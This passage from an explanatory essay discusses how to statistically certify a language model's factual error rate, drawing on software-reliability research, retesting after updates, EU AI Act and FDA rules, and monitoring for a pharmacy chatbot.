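The certificate also needs an expiry date, even if the system stays the same, because facts change. Suppose 1% of the correct answers go out of date each year (an invented figure). A model that answers from memory and starts with an error rate of 0.1% will reach 0.2% after about five weeks.

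### The rule of three

Testers can work out how many questions they need from a simple formula. If a model has an error rate of p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model answers 300 questions without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions answered without an error.

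Any error the testers find raises the limit:

| Errors found | Limit after 300 questions | Limit after 3,000 questions | Questions needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% | 10,500 |

A model has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it would answer all 3,000 questions correctly only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true error rate of about one in 28,500. A developer who expects a few errors should therefore plan a larger test that allows for them.

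### Why reruns don't replace new questions

A tester can count ten answers to each of 300 questions as 3,000 separate tests only if repeated answers to the same question are independent. Suppose a model always gets 1% of all possible questions wrong and always gets the rest right. About 5% of random 300-question samples will contain none of the questions it gets wrong, and rerunning those samples will never reveal the errors.

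A standard formula for correlated data gives a rough idea of how much the reruns add. With N questions, K runs of each and a correlation of ρ between runs, the effective number of independent answers is

NK/[1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.78, as in Cacioli's test of Llama 3, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to 3,000/8.02, or about 374, independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on the error rate, not 0.1%. Even unlimited reruns of the 300 questions would be equivalent to only 300/0.78, or about 385, independent answers.

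This is an approximation, because the formula describes the precision of an average, while the rule of three applies to a test with no errors. Llama 3 also got most of Cacioli's questions wrong, and the correlation may differ for a model that rarely fails. A cautious tester would count only the 300 questions and put the limit at 1%.

Reruns do count toward the sample when the certificate covers a single question, as with each of the pharmacy's critical questions, because the population is then all future answers to that question.

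### What an update does to the list of errors

Suppose a model answers 400 of 10,000 questions wrongly, an error rate of 4%. An update corrects 250 of these errors and introduces 200 new ones, so the error rate falls to 3.5%. Of the new version's 350 errors, 200 (57%) are on questions the old version answered correctly.

The update can make the whole system worse even though the model has improved. If the operator had corrected all 400 old errors by adding the right facts to the prompt, customers would have received no false answers to these 10,000 questions before the update. If those corrections still work after the update, customers would receive 200 false answers, because nobody has written corrections for the new errors.

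A new certificate could build on the old one, because the new error rate can't exceed the old rate plus the rate of negative flips. If the old limit was 0.1% and 3,000 fresh questions produce no negative flips, the new limit is 0.2%. The confidence drops to 90%, since each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. A direct test with 3,000 questions would give a better result, but the comparison needs less human work because people only have to check the questions on which the two versions disagree. There should be few of these if both versions are nearly always right.

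### Certifying software by testing

Engineers had the same problem with aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

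Testing a language model is easier in one respect, because a tester can run thousands of copies at once and a typical answer takes seconds or minutes. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If writing and checking a question takes ten minutes, 3,000 questions take 500 hours. Testing for a limit of one error in a million would require three million questions, or about 250 years of full-time work.

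When answers are graded automatically, the test result depends on how well the judge detects false ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long software tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of recognising failures have become more important. If a judge catches only 80% of false answers, a test of 3,000 questions with no detected errors gives an upper limit on the error rate of 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%. To establish the 80% figure, people have to check a sample of false answers.

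An error-free test is weaker evidence of future reliability than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that when a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion about it should give it only a one-half chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 correct answers there is about an even chance of at least one error in the next 3,000.

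They also examined whether testers can gain confidence faster by correcting each fault they find. In one military command system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves the program less. The same will happen to someone who corrects a chatbot's false answers as users report them, because common questions come up early and rare ones may not come up for years.

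Most models of this process assume that corrections work, or at least that setbacks average out. Littlewood and Strigini warn that for critical software there is no limit to how much damage a bad correction can do. Testers can regain their earlier confidence only by running the corrected program for a long time. A language model update may change answers on any subject, so the warning applies even more strongly to it than to the repair of one known fault.

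The table shows how well the main assumptions behind these calculations fit a language model.

| Assumption | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The test inputs resemble real use | Only if they come from real users, and users may ask a new version different things |
| The tests are independent | Yes for separately drawn questions asked once each, but not for reruns, groups of related questions or faults that affect a whole day |
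| The program stays the same | Nearly, with a pinned snapshot; not with an alias |
| The tester recognises every failure | No, because judges and reference answers contain mistakes |

Random variation in the answers does not violate any of these assumptions. If each question is a fresh random draw and the model answers it once, the chance of an error is the average error rate, whether or not the errors are stable across reruns.

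Dependence between tests is harder to handle because testers may not notice it. Claude Opus 5's results on the impossible engineering problems dropped sharply between two rounds of tests, so a test on a single day could have given a misleading result. For error-free tests, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious limits that include the assessor's doubts about independence, but the assessor still has to decide how large those doubts should be.

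Another possible shortcut is to combine several models. If two models each answer 1% of questions wrongly and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.01%. An operator could then test each model separately, show an answer only when the two agree, and claim an error rate of at most 0.01%.

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by combining programs written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed one million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. Language models share errors too, even across companies, so an operator who combines them would have to measure directly how often they are wrong together. Showing that this rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 questions.

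### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Regulators sometimes accept a new product because it is at least as good as an old one. In the United States, manufacturers can get simplified approval for a medical device by showing it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a changed system be at least as safe as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such arguments can prove about software.

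In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure rate, p_old, and has a confidence of c that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the highest expected failure rate consistent with these beliefs is

1 − c(1 − p_old).

If p_old is 0.1% and c is 95%, the result is 5.1%. It is so high because the assessor has not said how bad the new system might be in the remaining 5% of cases, so the calculation assumes it would always fail then.

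A short test removes most of that risk, since a system that always fails can't pass it. The paper also gives a formula for the highest expected failure rate after a test with no failures. With the same figures, 100 correct answers lower that rate from 5.1% to about 0.12%, and 300 lower it to about 0.11%.

These results look much better than those from the rule of three, but they depend almost entirely on the assessor's 95% confidence. An assessor with that much confidence already has a 95% limit of 0.1% before asking the new version any questions. The evidence on language models doesn't justify such confidence. In Xu and Wu's tests of two successive GPT updates on three benchmarks, accuracy fell in two of the six comparisons. To reach 95%, an assessor would need to compare the two versions directly, which is most of the work the method was supposed to save.

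Even if an assessor is certain that the new version is better, reusing the old version's figures can make them overconfident. Suppose the old version's error rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1%. An assessor who assumes the same of the new version will be almost certain after 1,000 correct answers that it never fails, because a model with a 1% error rate would almost never answer that many correctly in a row. But if the update would have reduced a 1% error rate to 0.1%, there is still a 27% chance that the new version has that lower rate, because a model with a 0.1% error rate answers 1,000 questions correctly 37% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing an old system's figures carries this risk in general.

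Their method also assumes that the new system does the same job under the same conditions. That is plausible when a power station replaces a shutdown system. But a new language model may reason for longer, search more documents or attract users with harder questions, in which case the old error rate would no longer be the right starting point.

### What the rules require after an update

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and some AI in regulated products like medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. It does not set a maximum error rate or a separate limit for false statements. A chatbot for general questions is usually not high-risk, so this requirement doesn't cover it.

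The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. This exemption could give some operators a reason to keep an old model, even if a newer one makes fewer errors.

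Once the requirements apply, a "substantial modification" will make a new conformity assessment necessary. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a vendor who replaces the language model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly changes its accuracy. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the vendor wrote in the original assessment. A vendor who describes the expected changes broadly enough may avoid a new assessment. (The paper comes from a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series.)

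Under EU guidance on product rules, a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This makes sense for a machine that gets a new motor but keeps the same casing. With a new language model, nobody can tell in advance which answers are unaffected, so a tester would have to repeat all the factual tests. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

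An approved update can also cause errors in a system that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program estimates the risk of surgery, and a second program raises alarms about patients based on this estimate. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan approved in advance, and its estimates improve. But the alarms may become less reliable, because the second vendor tested its program with the old estimates. The same could happen when a chatbot update changes answers that another program uses as input.

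Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. It must instead publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve certain changes to an AI-based medical device in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the tests for each change and the likely effects on safety. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan, but changes outside the plan may need one. This approach suits factual testing well because a plan could require every new version to pass a fixed test with a stated error limit. However, it applies only to medical devices, and the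 guidance sets no general limit for false answers.

In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, FDA scientists Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) write that "hallucination" has no generally accepted definition for medical devices, and propose counting only plausible errors as hallucinations. They also distinguish errors that affect the device's performance from harmless ones. On their account, a device that makes fewer harmful errors than its predecessor could still lead to worse outcomes, because doctors may miss the more plausible ones. An overall error rate would not reveal this, so a medical certificate should also report how often qualified users notice false answers.

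The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses false statements most directly. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists them as a risk, which it calls "confabulation", and recommends ways to measure and reduce them. But the profile is voluntary, and it doesn't set an error limit or require retesting after an update.

### Snapshot, process or monitoring

A certificate could apply to one fixed snapshot, to the developer's way of working, or to a system under continuous observation.

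Testing a snapshot provides the most direct evidence, but the result may soon be useless. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, while one person would need more than 12 weeks to prepare 3,000 questions. Supporters of snapshot certificates can reply that most of this work is reusable. Testers can give the next version the same questions within hours, as long as the answers are still correct and nobody has used the questions to train the model or adjust the prompt. Operators who need to use the same version for longer can choose an open model and keep a copy.

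Certifying the developer's process would avoid a new certificate for every version. The difficulty is that a good record proves less than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for the chance that the next product of a method will succeed after n successes in n attempts. If the observer starts with no opinion about the method, this chance is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten updates that all met the required error rate, the chance that the next one will fail is still 1 in 12, or about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) add that good practice doesn't guarantee a highly reliable product. They found that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, could not agree on what following its recommended practices proved about a system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recommends statistical testing, but states that such tests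 can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

The best argument for process certificates is that the process can include a test of every version, as in the FDA's plans. If a developer must have each version answer 3,000 fresh questions without an error before releasing it, a version with an error rate of 0.2% will pass about once in 400 attempts. An outside auditor would need to see the failed attempts too, because otherwise a developer could submit slightly different versions until one passes by luck.

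Continuous monitoring covers users' actual questions and can detect unannounced changes by the provider, but it finds errors only after users have received them. Suppose the pharmacy has people check 100 randomly chosen answers a day and raises an alarm if they find at least eight false ones in 30 days. At the certified error rate of 0.1%, they will find three on average, and a false alarm will occur in about 1% of such periods. If the rate rises to 0.5%, they will find about 15 on average, and the alarm will go off in 98% of such periods. Over those 30 days, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day will give about 1,500 false answers.

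Advocates of monitoring can reply that a test before release would have missed a later change. But monitoring has this advantage only if it relies on random samples. User complaints are a poor substitute because people rarely report a false answer they believe.

The three approaches work best together, with the snapshot test as the basis because it alone measures a particular model's error rate before anyone relies on the model. Rules for the developer's process can require a new test after every change, and monitoring can show that a certificate no longer applies. For the pharmacy, a reasonable certificate would expire after three months, or earlier if the model, prompt or documents change or monitoring raises an alarm. The three-month limit is a matter of judgement, and a chatbot that answers questions about current prices would need a much shorter one.

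For some questions, even a limit of 0.1% is too high. If 100,000 people ask about maximum doses, 100 of them could receive a false answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest designing the system around a program so that safety doesn't depend on the program being almost perfect. British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for example, did not allow engineers to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the stations needed separate protection as well. Similarly, the pharmacy can use ordinary software to recognise questions about doses and display the figure from a table that a pharmacist has checked. The certificate then has to cover how reliably the software recognises these questions and whether the table is correct, and a new version of the language model changes neither.
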